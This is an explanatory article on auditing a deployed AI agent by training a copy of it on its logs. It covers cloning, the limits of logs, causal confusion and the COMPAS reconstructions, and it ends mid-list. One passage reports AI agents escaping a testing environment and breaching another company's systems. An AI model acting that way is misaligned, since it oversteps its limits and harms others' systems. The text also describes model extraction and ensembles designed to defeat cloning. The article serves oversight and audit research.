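# Copying a deployed AI agent from its logs in order to audit it

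## What is a copy trained on an agent's logs, and why would an auditor want one?

An AI agent usually leaves records of what it does. An auditor who cannot access the agent can train a second model on those records to act as the agent did, and then examine that model. Engineers have trained machines by imitation since around 1990, mostly to get them to do a job, whereas an auditor wants to find out how one particular system behaves, including its faults.

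Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds without human approval. An auditor has 50,000 transcripts of its conversations and wants to know how it handles rare requests, such as a refund claim from someone who says they act for a dead relative. If one conversation in 10,000 involves such a claim, the transcripts contain about five. That is too few to tell the agent's usual behavior from a one-off, and the auditor cannot produce more because they have no way to run the agent.

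An *agent* is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, such as a game player, a robot or a language model using tools. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into probabilities for its next action. A *log* is a stored record of what the agent observed and did. A language-model agent's log is also called a transcript. The *original* is the deployed agent under audit, and the *copy* is the model the auditor trains to imitate it.

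Logs vary a lot in what they contain. The test framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) stores the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the full text that went into each model call, every tool call, and every change to the agent's memory and files. An outside auditor will often get less. For example, *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) points out that an observer of a real deployment can't see the agent's private reasoning.

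### How the copy learns

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: the recorded situation is the input and the recorded action is the right answer. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, break it into four steps. Collect the demonstrations, choose a form for the policy (a neural network, say), choose a loss function that measures how far the policy's actions lie from the recorded ones, and adjust the policy's parameters until the loss is small. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded action. Write θ for the parameters, h for everything the agent had observed and done up to some moment, and a for the action it then took. Cloning then means:

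choose θ to maximise Σ log π(a | h; θ), summed over every recorded action.

These are the parameters under which the recorded actions, taken together, were most probable. (The logarithm turns a long product of probabilities into a sum.)

Ten records from the refund agent are enough to show how copying works. Each record is reduced to one observation, whether the customer attached a receipt, and one of two actions, paying the refund or passing the request to a human. The last two columns describe the best-fitting copy.

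| Record | Receipt? | Recorded action | Copy's probability for that action | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | refund | 0.833 | −0.182 |
| 2 | yes | refund | 0.833 | −0.182 |
| 3 | yes | refund | 0.833 | −0.182 |
| 4 | yes | refund | 0.833 | −0.182 |
| 5 | yes | refund | 0.833 | −0.182 |
| 6 | yes | pass on | 0.167 | −1.792 |
| 7 | no | pass on | 0.750 | −0.288 |
| 8 | no | pass on | 0.750 | −0.288 |
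| 9 | no | pass on | 0.750 | −0.288 |
| 10 | no | refund | 0.250 | −1.386 |

This copy has two parameters: p, the probability of a refund with a receipt, and q, the probability of a refund without one. The sum to maximise is 5 ln p + ln(1 − p) + ln q + 3 ln(1 − q). Setting the derivatives to zero gives p = 5/6 and q = 1/4, which are the frequencies in the table. The sum is then −4.95, compared with −6.93 for a copy that tossed a fair coin each time.

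Suppose the retailer's rule is to give a refund when the customer has a receipt and pass the request on otherwise, so records 6 and 10 are mistakes. A copy that follows the rule 99 times in 100 scores −9.29, which is worse than the coin. The objective doesn't measure whether an action was right, so the best copy makes the same mistakes as the original, at the same rate.

A real copy has far more than two parameters and uses them in every situation, so what it learns from common requests shapes its response to rare ones. The auditor relies on this, but the copy's response to a rare request may not match the agent's. The ten records include nobody acting for a dead relative, so no term in the sum measures how the copy handles such a request.

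The standard early example is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the 1988 version on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes and proposed, but did not yet try, training it on a human driver. He did so in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The network took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image as input and learned to output the driver's current steering direction. After a person had driven for about five minutes at about 4 miles per hour, the network could drive the same road, including stretches it had never seen, at up to 20 miles per hour.

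Two of Pomerleau's problems also apply to audits. First, the driver kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings never showed how to get back from the edge, and a cloned policy that strays a little can then stray a lot. Pomerleau shifted and rotated each image 14 ways and used geometry to calculate the corrected steering, but an auditor can't use geometry to work out the correct responses to altered refund requests. Second, on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side, the network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other, because it had learned to steer mostly by the ditch. It had matched the driver's actions, but probably for a different reason.

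### Extraction, distillation and what the auditor can reach

Two related techniques also train one model on another's behaviour. In *model extraction*, the copier sends inputs to a model and trains on the answers, often against the owner's wishes. In *distillation*, a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, either from text the teacher produced (sequence distillation) or from the probabilities it assigned to possible tokens (logit distillation). The training step is much the same in all these methods, but they differ in who chose the inputs and how much of each answer the copier sees. Sequence distillation on conversations that customers started is the same as behavioural cloning.

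Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* that extracting an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) can be treated as imitation, provided the copier searches the same class of policies that the original came from. Their attacker could start the agent in its normal environment and watch it, but could not choose the situations it faced or see its action probabilities. The refund auditor is in a similar position, except that the attacker could always collect more observations.

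An auditor's access runs roughly from less to more as follows.

**Logs only.** The auditor sees what the agent did in situations that its users and chance supplied.

With **query access**, the auditor chooses the input and sees the output. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it lets the auditor test the system on cases that have not yet come up. The refund auditor lacks this access, and the copy is an attempt to make up for that.

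With access to **output probabilities**, an auditor can learn from one query that the agent has a 3% chance of issuing a wrongful refund. Estimating that from answers alone would take many repeated queries. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers, whose scores carry more information than their yes-or-no decisions.

An auditor who has the model's weights can run it at will and look at its internal activations. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more than queries.

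The order is only rough, because an auditor can have one kind of access without the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists system logs, query interfaces and weights as separate things that a company may grant. The colour labels common in this literature don't help much either, because papers use them differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has logs, prompts and tool records but not the model's internals, and calls this the most common position in practice. *Sequential Fairness Auditing* uses the same word for access to scores. More access also doesn't help every audit equally. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) varied all three resources and found that data and computing power mattered more than model access for estimating a classifier's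 bias between two groups, but that access was decisive for catching a developer who had swapped in false answers.

An auditor may have only logs, partly because companies resist giving more access. They cite trade secrets and privacy, and Goyal and colleagues note that even a query interface lets outsiders distil a model. Logging is also becoming a legal duty, since the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic recording of events. Access can be narrow even after a serious incident. In 2026, autonomous agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. METR, an organisation that evaluates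 AI models, has since argued that investigators need to run the models themselves as well as read complete transcripts, as The Decoder reported in August 2026.

### Performing as well and acting alike

People copy agents for two reasons that are easy to run together. One is to get a policy that does the task as well as the original (*task performance*). The other is to get a policy that does what the original does, mistakes included (*fidelity*). Chen and colleagues put a number on each. Let the original take actions a₁ … a_T, and the copy b₁ … b_T, over the same sequence of states s₁ … s_T, and let r be the reward for an action in a state. An extraction is a (δ, ξ)-extraction if, for every such sequence,

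|E[Σ r(sᵢ, aᵢ)] − E[Σ r(sᵢ, bᵢ)]| ≤ δ, and

E[d(a₁ … a_T, b₁ … b_T)] ≤ ξ.

The bound δ limits the gap in expected total reward. The bound ξ limits the expected distance d between the two distributions of actions. For d, Chen and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

A small δ does not guarantee a small ξ. If each action that follows the retailer's rule on the ten refund requests earns one point, the original's expected score is 5 on the six requests with receipts and 3 on the four without, for a total of 8. A copy that refunds two-thirds of the requests with receipts and none of those without has an expected score of 4 on each group, which also totals 8, so δ is zero. But this copy never pays a wrongful refund, so an auditor who examined it would clear an agent that refunds a quarter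 of the requests without receipts.

To prove that a good imitation is also a good extraction, Chen and colleagues have to assume that the actions on which the two policies differ carry less than δ in reward. That assumption can fail even if the policies differ on only one action, because that action could be a very large refund.

An audit therefore needs a faithful copy, which rules out some otherwise sensible engineering. Gammelli and colleagues describe variants of cloning that keep only the highest-scoring demonstrations, or give better actions more weight, to learn better from mixed-quality data. These variants help someone building a robot, but they would discard or down-weight record 10, which is the evidence an auditor needs.

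### What an auditor could do with a copy

The obvious use of a copy is to ask what-if questions. The auditor takes a recorded conversation, changes one detail (the receipt is missing, the sum is ten times larger) and sees what the copy does next. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of this method to models that its auditors can run. It cuts off a real coding-agent transcript, an automated auditor continues from there, steering towards a chosen kind of misbehaviour, and a judge decides whether the misbehaviour appeared. Auditors who cannot run the original agent could use a copy in the same set-up, though its responses after the cut would be predictions of what the original would have done.

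An auditor can also use a copy to search for failures quickly, since it can answer a hundred thousand invented requests overnight without paying out any money. There is some reason to think the original shares the copy's weaknesses. Chen and colleagues found that having a copy significantly raised the success rate of attacks on the original, because misleading inputs built against the copy often worked against the original too. Their tasks were simple games and control problems, so I would not rely on that result for a language-model agent. A failure found this way is best treated as a lead to check against the transcripts or to give the operator as one specific test.

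Some auditors may want a copy that is simpler than the original, so that a person can read it. *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020) fitted decision trees to the behaviour of simulated vehicles on five road layouts, using only observed states and actions. Even the smallest trees tested predicted more than 90% of actions on average. But the vehicles were driven by two hand-written controllers, one of them itself a decision tree, which are much easier to copy than a neural network. Trees fitted to data from the smallest layout alone also did badly on other layouts. An auditor still needs to check that a readable copy behaves like the original, and comparing their rules may not show this. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which extracts rules from the logs of reinforcement-learning agents, found that the overlap between two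 sets of rules did not indicate whether the agents behaved alike.

Finally, the original may no longer exist, because providers update and retire models, sometimes without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks, and the provider changes the model before the regulator investigates. The regulator can reproduce the harmful pattern in a surrogate (a stand-in model) but cannot tell whether the original model or its inputs caused it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate the resulting conclusion as low-confidence.

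Logs from before the change at least come from the right agent, if the auditor can identify them. A model's name may not refer to a stable system, so the framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* records both the model the researcher requested and the one the provider reports. If the 50,000 refund transcripts come from both before and after an unrecorded update, the copy will blend two agents, and the auditor may be examining an agent that was never deployed.

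## What do logs reveal about the policy that produced them, and what do they leave open?

If the refund auditor had unlimited transcripts instead of 50,000, sampling error would disappear. In any situation that kept recurring, the share of conversations in which the agent paid would settle at its true probability of paying. But the auditor would still know nothing about how the agent treats a request that no customer ever made.

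### Situations that never came up

Let h again be the agent's history up to some moment, and let f(h) be how often that history comes up in its ordinary work. Unlimited logs determine the action probabilities π(a | h) for every history where f(h) is above zero, but they don't constrain π(a | h) where f(h) is zero.

The proof uses a second policy that matches the original wherever f(h) is above zero and differs everywhere else. If both policies serve the same customers, their first actions have the same probabilities, so the customers' replies do too, and so does every situation after that. Neither policy ever reaches a situation where they differ, so both produce any given log with the same probability. No statistical method can tell from logs which is the original.

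If nobody has ever claimed a refund on behalf of a dead relative, the logs can't show whether the agent would pay at once or call in a human. A copy will still do one or the other when the auditor tests it with such a claim. Its response comes from its own design and, if it is a language model, largely from its *base model*, the pretrained model that the auditor started from. If the base model is cautious about bereavement, the copy will probably look cautious too, and the auditor will have learned about the base model rather than the deployed agent.

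An assumption about the original agent can settle what the logs leave open. If the auditor knew that the agent paid every claim below some fixed sum and no others, a few hundred transcripts might be enough to work out the sum and predict how the agent would respond to claims nobody has made. Chen and colleagues made this kind of assumption when they required the copier to search the same class of policies that the original came from. But an auditor can use logs only to refute such an assumption, not to confirm it beyond the situations they contain.

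Text makes this harder because almost every h in a real transcript of a long conversation occurs only once, so the auditor can't count what the agent does in exactly the same situation. The copy has to pool conversations that it treats as alike, and its design again determines which ones those are.

### Auditing on the wrong population

The same gap can distort an audit of the original itself. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, consider an auditor who sends invented applicants to a platform's model because the platform won't reveal who its real applicants are. The auditor wants to know the *demographic parity* gap, which is the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions. Write G(m, D) for the gap of model m in the true population D, and G(m, D′) for its gap in the auditor's population D′. Let α be the largest difference between the probabilities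 that the two populations give to any event (the total variation distance). The theorem is that there are populations and a model for which

|G(m, D) − G(m, D′)| = α.

The proof uses an example in which each applicant has a random number between 0 and 1, a switch that is on or off, and an equal chance of belonging to group 0 or group 1. When the switch is off, the model approves anyone whose number is above 0.5. When it is on, the model approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. In the true population the switch is always off, so the approval rate is 50% in both groups and the gap is zero. In the auditor's population the switch is on for a share α of applicants. With α = 0.1, the approval rates are 55% for group 1 and 45% for group 0, so the auditor reports a ten-point gap.

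An auditor with only logs is more likely to make the reverse mistake. If the switch is off throughout last year's logs but on for a tenth of this year's customers, the auditor can find no gap when the true gap is ten points. A copy trained on those logs can't reveal the gap, because nothing in them shows what the switch does. The error can also exceed α. If a group makes up 10% of applicants, replacing 1% of all applicants, all within that group, can change the group's approval rate by ten points.

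Ordinary data can produce equally large errors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues took a model trained on Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Its true gap between men and women was 0.01. When they measured the gap on people from other states, the estimate was off by about 0.13 on average. A common rule of thumb tolerates gaps up to 0.2. Data from six states, including Nebraska and Utah, would have led the auditor to the wrong conclusion.

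### How many episodes a rare behaviour needs

If a behaviour is rare but does occur, logs can reveal it in principle, and the question is how many the auditor needs. Suppose it occurs in one episode in 100,000, independently each time. A log of n episodes then contains no example with probability

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/100,000).

If a behaviour occurs independently in one of every 100,000 episodes, a log of 100,000 episodes will contain one example on average, but has a probability of e⁻¹, or about 0.37, of containing none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/100,000) episodes, or about 300,000. The refund auditor's 50,000 transcripts would have a 61% chance of containing no example.

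If n episodes contain no example of a misbehavior, the auditor can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. For 50,000 clean transcripts, that limit is 6 in 100,000, so an agent that handles a million conversations a month could still be misbehaving in about 60 of them.

A copy also learns little from one example. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of at least five examples needs about 915,000 episodes. The behaviour is so rare that underestimating its probability barely changes the training objective. Over 100,000 episodes, a copy that gives the behaviour a tenth of its true probability scores, on average, 1.4 units of log-probability lower than one that gives it the correct probability. Record 10 in the refund table alone lowered the best-fitting copy's score by about that much.

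How an auditor can study a rare behaviour depends on whether the input is rare or the agent's response to it is. If one customer in 100,000 acts for a dead relative and the agent always pays them, a single transcript is informative, and the auditor can test the copy on many similar claims. If the agent instead pays one in 100,000 ordinary claims twice, for no visible reason, no special input brings the behaviour out, and the auditor depends on the copy getting a very small probability right.

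These figures assume that episodes are independent and the rate is steady. A behaviour triggered by a particular phrase can violate both assumptions, since the phrase may not appear in even a very long log.

### Inputs missing from the log

So far h has meant everything the agent observed, but an auditor's log usually holds only part of that. Call the recorded part x and the rest u. From unlimited logs, a copy learns

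P(a | x) = Σ P(u | x) π(a | x, u), summed over the possible values of u.

This is the agent's behaviour averaged over the hidden inputs, in whatever proportions they had when the log was made.

In the ten refund records, the agent refunded a quarter of the customers who had no receipt, which looked like an occasional mistake. Suppose instead that its standing instructions are to refund premium members without a receipt, that the transcripts don't show membership, and that a quarter of the customers without receipts are premium members. The best copy would refund each customer without a receipt with probability 1/4. This matches the log perfectly but misrepresents how the original treats every one of these customers, because the original always refunds premium members and never refunds the others. An auditor who examined the copy would report that the agent is erratic, when the original follows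 a fixed rule. If a membership drive then raised the premium share of customers without receipts to a half, the original's refund rate for this group would double, while the copy's would remain 1/4.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a driving example. A human driver brakes on seeing the tail light of the car in front, but the imitator's inputs don't include that light. The imitator can match how often the driver brakes overall, but not when. Cloning still works if the missing input doesn't affect the action or can be determined from the recorded inputs.

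A language-model agent's log can lack many of the agent's inputs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, marks both the system instructions and the model's output messages as opt-in, so a company that keeps the defaults may store neither. Tool calls can also be recorded incompletely. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. It proposes measuring both the share of relevant actions that appear in the record (*action coverage rate*) and whether each is recorded in enough detail to reconstruct it (*record fidelity*). For someone training a copy, losing the returned data is more serious than losing the query, because the agent's next action probably depended on that data.

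A log may also omit the notes from earlier conversations that an agent consulted before acting. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, concludes that without a record of which notes the agent retrieved, an auditor can only guess which of them caused an action. Logs often omit the agent's reasoning too. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts reasoning as recorded only when a log includes it explicitly, since prompts, responses and actions don't supply it. Missing reasoning is less harmful than a missing system prompt if the agent's reasoning was based entirely on logged inputs. A copy can then learn to go directly from those inputs to the action, though it may need more examples.

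### An unrecorded choice among several policies

A provider may run two versions of an agent side by side, and the log may not show which of them handled which conversation. The missing input is then the policy itself. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, turned this into a defence against cloning. They train several policies together, pick one at random at the start of each episode and keep it until the end. An observer who records only states and actions, and clones them, ends up with

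π_clone(a | s) = Σ p(i | s) πᵢ(a | s), summed over the policies i,

where p(i | s) is the probability that policy i was in charge, given that the agent was in state s. The clone in effect picks a policy afresh at every step. Zhan and colleagues trained the policies so that the ensemble did well at the task and this step-by-step mixture did badly.

The test used a 10-by-10 grid in which the agent loses one point for every step until it reaches a corner. An optimal policy scores about −9 on average. Ensembles of two policies designed to conflict averaged −16.24, while clones trained on a million of their recorded steps averaged −44.27. Pairs of ordinary policies with a similar score performed about the same when cloned (−16.74 against −16.67), so the drop came from the conflict between the policies.

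Ordinary versions can mislead an audit even when they don't affect average performance. Suppose each customer submits ten claims, and the provider randomly assigns each customer to version A, which pays all ten, or version B, which pays none. A copy that looks at one claim at a time pays each with probability 1/2, so its average payout is right. But it pays all ten claims for only about one customer in a thousand (1 in 1,024), while the original does so for half of its customers. An auditor using this copy would underestimate the risk of a very large payout by a factor of about 500.

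Giving the copy the whole conversation as input solves this problem. After the first claim, the conversation shows whether the agent paid, so the copy can match the right version. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this. When they gave the observer a memory of earlier states, training produced ensembles that were either optimal or crippled, and the clone did nearly as well as the ensemble in both cases. Copies of language-model agents normally receive the conversation so far. The problem returns if the log splits conversations into separate model calls, or if the versions differ only in a decision that comes up once.

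### Learning a by-product instead of a cause

A copy can also go wrong because it has too many inputs. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a network that learns to drive from a camera behind the windscreen. The picture includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for several frames, so the light predicts braking in the next frame very well. The network learns to brake when the light is on, and on the road it never starts to brake. A second network, trained without the dashboard in the picture, has to rely on pedestrians in view to decide when to brake, and it drives well.

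The log determines p(a | x), the probability of an action when x is observed. To answer a what-if question, an auditor needs p(a | do(x)), the probability of the action when someone sets x and changes nothing else. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that p(a | x) doesn't in general give p(a | do(x)), because recorded inputs can reflect hidden circumstances that also affected the action. In the brake light example, p(brake | light on) is high, but switching the light on doesn't change what the driver does.

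De Haan and colleagues produced the effect on purpose in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to what the imitator could see. In the Atari games they printed it as a small symbol on the screen. Every policy reached near-zero error on recorded situations held back from training. Yet the policies that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to play as well or never did so. In Pong they predicted the expert's moves better than the others and scored lower. De Haan and colleagues also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues, from a near-photorealistic video game, where nobody had planted a misleading input:

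| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The problem persists with larger datasets. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, cloned a simulated drone pilot from about 5.5 million frames. The copy's velocity commands had a median error of 0.02 metres per second on held-out frames, but it failed all 60 of its test missions. To find out why, Lee swapped single inputs between frames. Replacing the camera image or the goal changed the copy's command by 0.01 metres per second, while replacing its record of the last command changed it by 0.85. The copy was mostly repeating the last command, which adds almost no error on recorded flights because a good pilot's command rarely changes much from one frame to the next. When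 Lee withheld the last command, the copy relied on the measured velocity instead.

A copy can learn to rely on a record of the agent's decision instead of the reasons for it. Suppose a refund agent writes "approved" in a case note just before it pays, and the copy learns to pay whenever the note is there. If the auditor removes the receipt from a conversation but leaves the note, the copy still pays. It then looks as if the agent ignores receipts, even though the original would never have written the note without one.

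With only logs, an auditor can use Lee's swap test to find which inputs a copy relies on, but not which inputs the original relies on. To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network to act under every possible guess about which inputs matter, then testing the guesses. The testing needs either an expert who will answer questions about new situations, which amounts to query access, or an environment in which to run the candidates and count their rewards. Even the rewards may not help an auditor much, because they are highest for the guess that leads to the best performance, and the original may have relied on inputs that are irrelevant to the task.

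*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) offers a remedy that needs only recordings, because it assumes that the misleading input is the previous action. An auditor who knows that the agent writes the case note after it decides likewise knows which input is misleading, and can delete the note before training.

### Reconstructing the COMPAS score

Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, ran into several of these problems. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), kept the formula secret. COMPAS should be easier to copy than an agent, because it gives each person one score instead of acting step by step, and the same answers should always produce the same score.

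ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses a log that the news organisation assembled from COMPAS scores and criminal records. ProPublica obtained scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request to the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 people scored before trial. Its reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

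ProPublica drew two conclusions about race. The first was that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. The second came from a regression on 6,172 defendants that used age, sex, race, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending to predict who would get a medium or high score. The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge and no earlier or later offences, the fitted chance of a medium or high score is 17.9%. For an otherwise identical black man, it is 25.9%. The ratio between the two is ProPublica's headline figure of "45 percent more likely".

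The first conclusion requires only the recorded scores and outcomes. The regression is a simple copy of COMPAS, and what it implies about race depends on whether the regression includes the right inputs in the right form.

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) built a more flexible copy from the same data. They trained two models of the same readable type, in which the prediction is a sum of curves, one for each input. The *mimic model* predicted the COMPAS score, and the *outcome model* predicted actual reoffending. Where the two models' curves for an input differ, COMPAS may be weighing that input differently than the outcomes justify. The curves for the number of earlier offences agreed closely. The mimic model assigned African Americans a higher risk than the outcomes supported and white defendants a lower one, although Tan and colleagues warn that the outcomes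 may themselves reflect discrimination.

The method worked where it could be checked. On 126,457 police stops scored by a known three-item formula, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other input a weight of zero. For a Chicago police score, the mimic model was given 16 inputs. The police said the score used eight of them, and the model gave no importance to the other eight.

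No type of model tried, from linear models to random forests, copied the COMPAS score with a root mean square error clearly below 2 on the 1-to-10 scale. If all ten scores were equally common, guessing the average every time would give an error of 2.9. More data hardly helped. Adding 3,000 people reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the training set to 1,000 raised it only to 2.1. This suggests that the data lacked relevant information about each person, rather than enough people.

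Tan and colleagues also devised a test for missing inputs. If COMPAS uses an input that the records lack, and that input predicts reoffending, the mimic model and the outcome model will tend to be wrong about the same people, because both lack it. For COMPAS, the correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 (a 95% interval). For the three other scores they tested, it was at or very near zero. A missing input that affects the score but does not predict reoffending produces no such correlation, so the test would miss the kind of input an auditor would want to find.

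Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, used Northpointe's documentation to work out how much was missing. The score is built from two ages and several subscales, each combining items from the questionnaire.

| Subscale | Score that uses it | Items the researchers had |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | general | 4 of 4 |
| History of noncompliance | violent | 3 of 5 |
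| History of violence | violent | 8 of 9 |
| Vocational and educational | both | 0 of 12 |
| Substance abuse | general | 0 of 10 |

They therefore had 4 of the 26 items behind the general score and 11 of the 26 behind the violent one. They argue that any model fitted to averages will attribute the missing items' effects to recorded inputs that correlate with them. They make this criticism of both ProPublica and Tan and colleagues.

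Rudin and colleagues got around this by looking at the lowest scores instead of the average ones. Apart from the two ages, every part of the formula should only add risk, so the lowest score at each age should belong to people with no record and no other risk factors, and should show the contribution of age alone. These lowest scores lie on a curve, not on the straight line implied by the published formula. Each extra year lowers the general score by 0.056 up to about age 33, by 0.033 from there to about 50, and by 0.021 after that. The method works even with most of the questionnaire missing, provided that the score is in fact a sum of its parts and that people with the lowest possible answers exist at most ages. Rudin and colleagues could check the second condition only for the subscales they had.

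The curve matters for the dispute about race. ProPublica's regression used three age bands, so it treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike. On the fitted curve, the 26-year-old's raw score is about 0.8 points higher from age alone. Race and age are correlated in the Broward data, so a regression with coarse age bands can attribute an effect of age to race. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve and predicted the rest of the general score, adding race cut their best model's error only from 0.521 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account.

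Missing facts also caused trouble for Rudin, Wang and Coker. Their 2018 preprint criticised ProPublica for assuming a straight-line effect of age, and the final version corrected this to say that ProPublica had used the three age bands. Both versions reported that COMPAS seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history. Northpointe replied that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. They repeated the analysis with arrests in their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), and found a clearer dependence on criminal history. Northpointe also called the published formula an informal description. Many researchers had written that COMPAS uses 137 inputs, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* disputes this and puts the number for the risk score at six.

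Rudin and colleagues are right that ProPublica's regression can't show that COMPAS uses race or a stand-in for it. Their own conclusion is also limited, because they lacked most of the questionnaire, including all the items on work and education, which they expected to be highly correlated with race. ProPublica's figures of 45% and 23% are better supported, because they describe what happened to the people in the records and don't depend on reconstructing COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues dispute the interpretation of those figures, and show that a model based on age alone would look just as unfair by the same measure.

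In a separate analysis, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici considered all the models that approximate COMPAS well and looked for the ones that depend on race most and least. This gives a range of possible dependence on race instead of a single estimate. An auditor could similarly train several different copies of an agent that fit the log equally well. If the copies disagree about claims for dead relatives, the log doesn't settle how the agent handles those claims. Even if they agree, their agreement may come from the base model they share.

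## Why can a copy that errs rarely go badly wrong when it acts on its own?

A copy's accuracy on recorded situations describes how it behaves when the original chooses the actions. Once the copy acts for itself, its actions determine what it sees next, and one mistake can lead to a situation the log doesn't cover.

Suppose the refund agent always asks for the order number, looks up the order, checks the purchase date, and then either pays or calls in a human. One day its copy skips the lookup. It is now discussing an order it has never seen, which happens in none of the transcripts. Training therefore did little to shape its next move, and a second error is more likely than the first was. The copy may guess the purchase date, which then becomes part of the conversation, and at the next step the copy treats it as a fact. This is called *compounding error*. It is a kind of *distribution shift*,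 a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters in use. Here, the copy's own errors cause the shift.

An *open-loop test*, which prompts the copy for its next action in situations taken from the logs, doesn't detect this problem, because after a wrong answer it moves on to the next recorded situation as if the copy had answered correctly. In a *closed-loop test*, the copy acts for itself, and its actions affect the situations it faces next.

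### One per cent over a hundred steps

Suppose a copy chooses the wrong action in 1% of the situations that the original reaches, and a task takes 100 steps. If a single error spoils that step and every later one, the copy is still on course after t steps with probability 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of good steps is

0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 62.8,

so the copy loses about 37 steps on average. If each error spoils only the step on which it occurs, the copy loses one.

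| Error rate per step | Steps in the task | Steps lost if no error is recoverable | Steps lost if each error costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37.2 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

In the last two rows, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss when errors are permanent, but only doubles it when they aren't.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this quadratic growth is the general worst case. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and write J(π) for the expected total cost of a policy π. Let ε be the probability that the copy π̂ disagrees with the original π*, averaged over the situations that the original reaches. Then

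J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

We can bound the copy's extra cost informally by picturing the copy and the original side by side with the same customer. Assuming the original always acts the same way in the same situation, the two go through identical situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they first disagree at step t is at most the copy's error rate at that step, εₜ. In the worst case, every remaining step then has a cost of 1. There are at most T of these steps, so the expected extra cost is at most T(ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the copy has T chances to go wrong, and each error can affect up to T steps.

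The cost can measure whatever the auditor cares about, such as the number of unjustified payments. The same argument limits how much lower the copy's cost can be than the original's. Both kinds of gap matter in an audit, because a copy that has strayed from the original's behavior may make payments the original would never make, or get stuck before reaching the stage where the original misbehaves.

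With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound T²ε is 100, which the cost can't exceed anyway. But *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a sequence-prediction example in which the expected number of mistakes does grow with T²ε while ε is small. The paper's formula fits a sequence in which one error makes every later prediction wrong until another error happens to correct it. At 1% and 100 steps, the formula gives about 29 wrong predictions.

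### Asking the original what it would have done

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Train a copy on recordings of the original.
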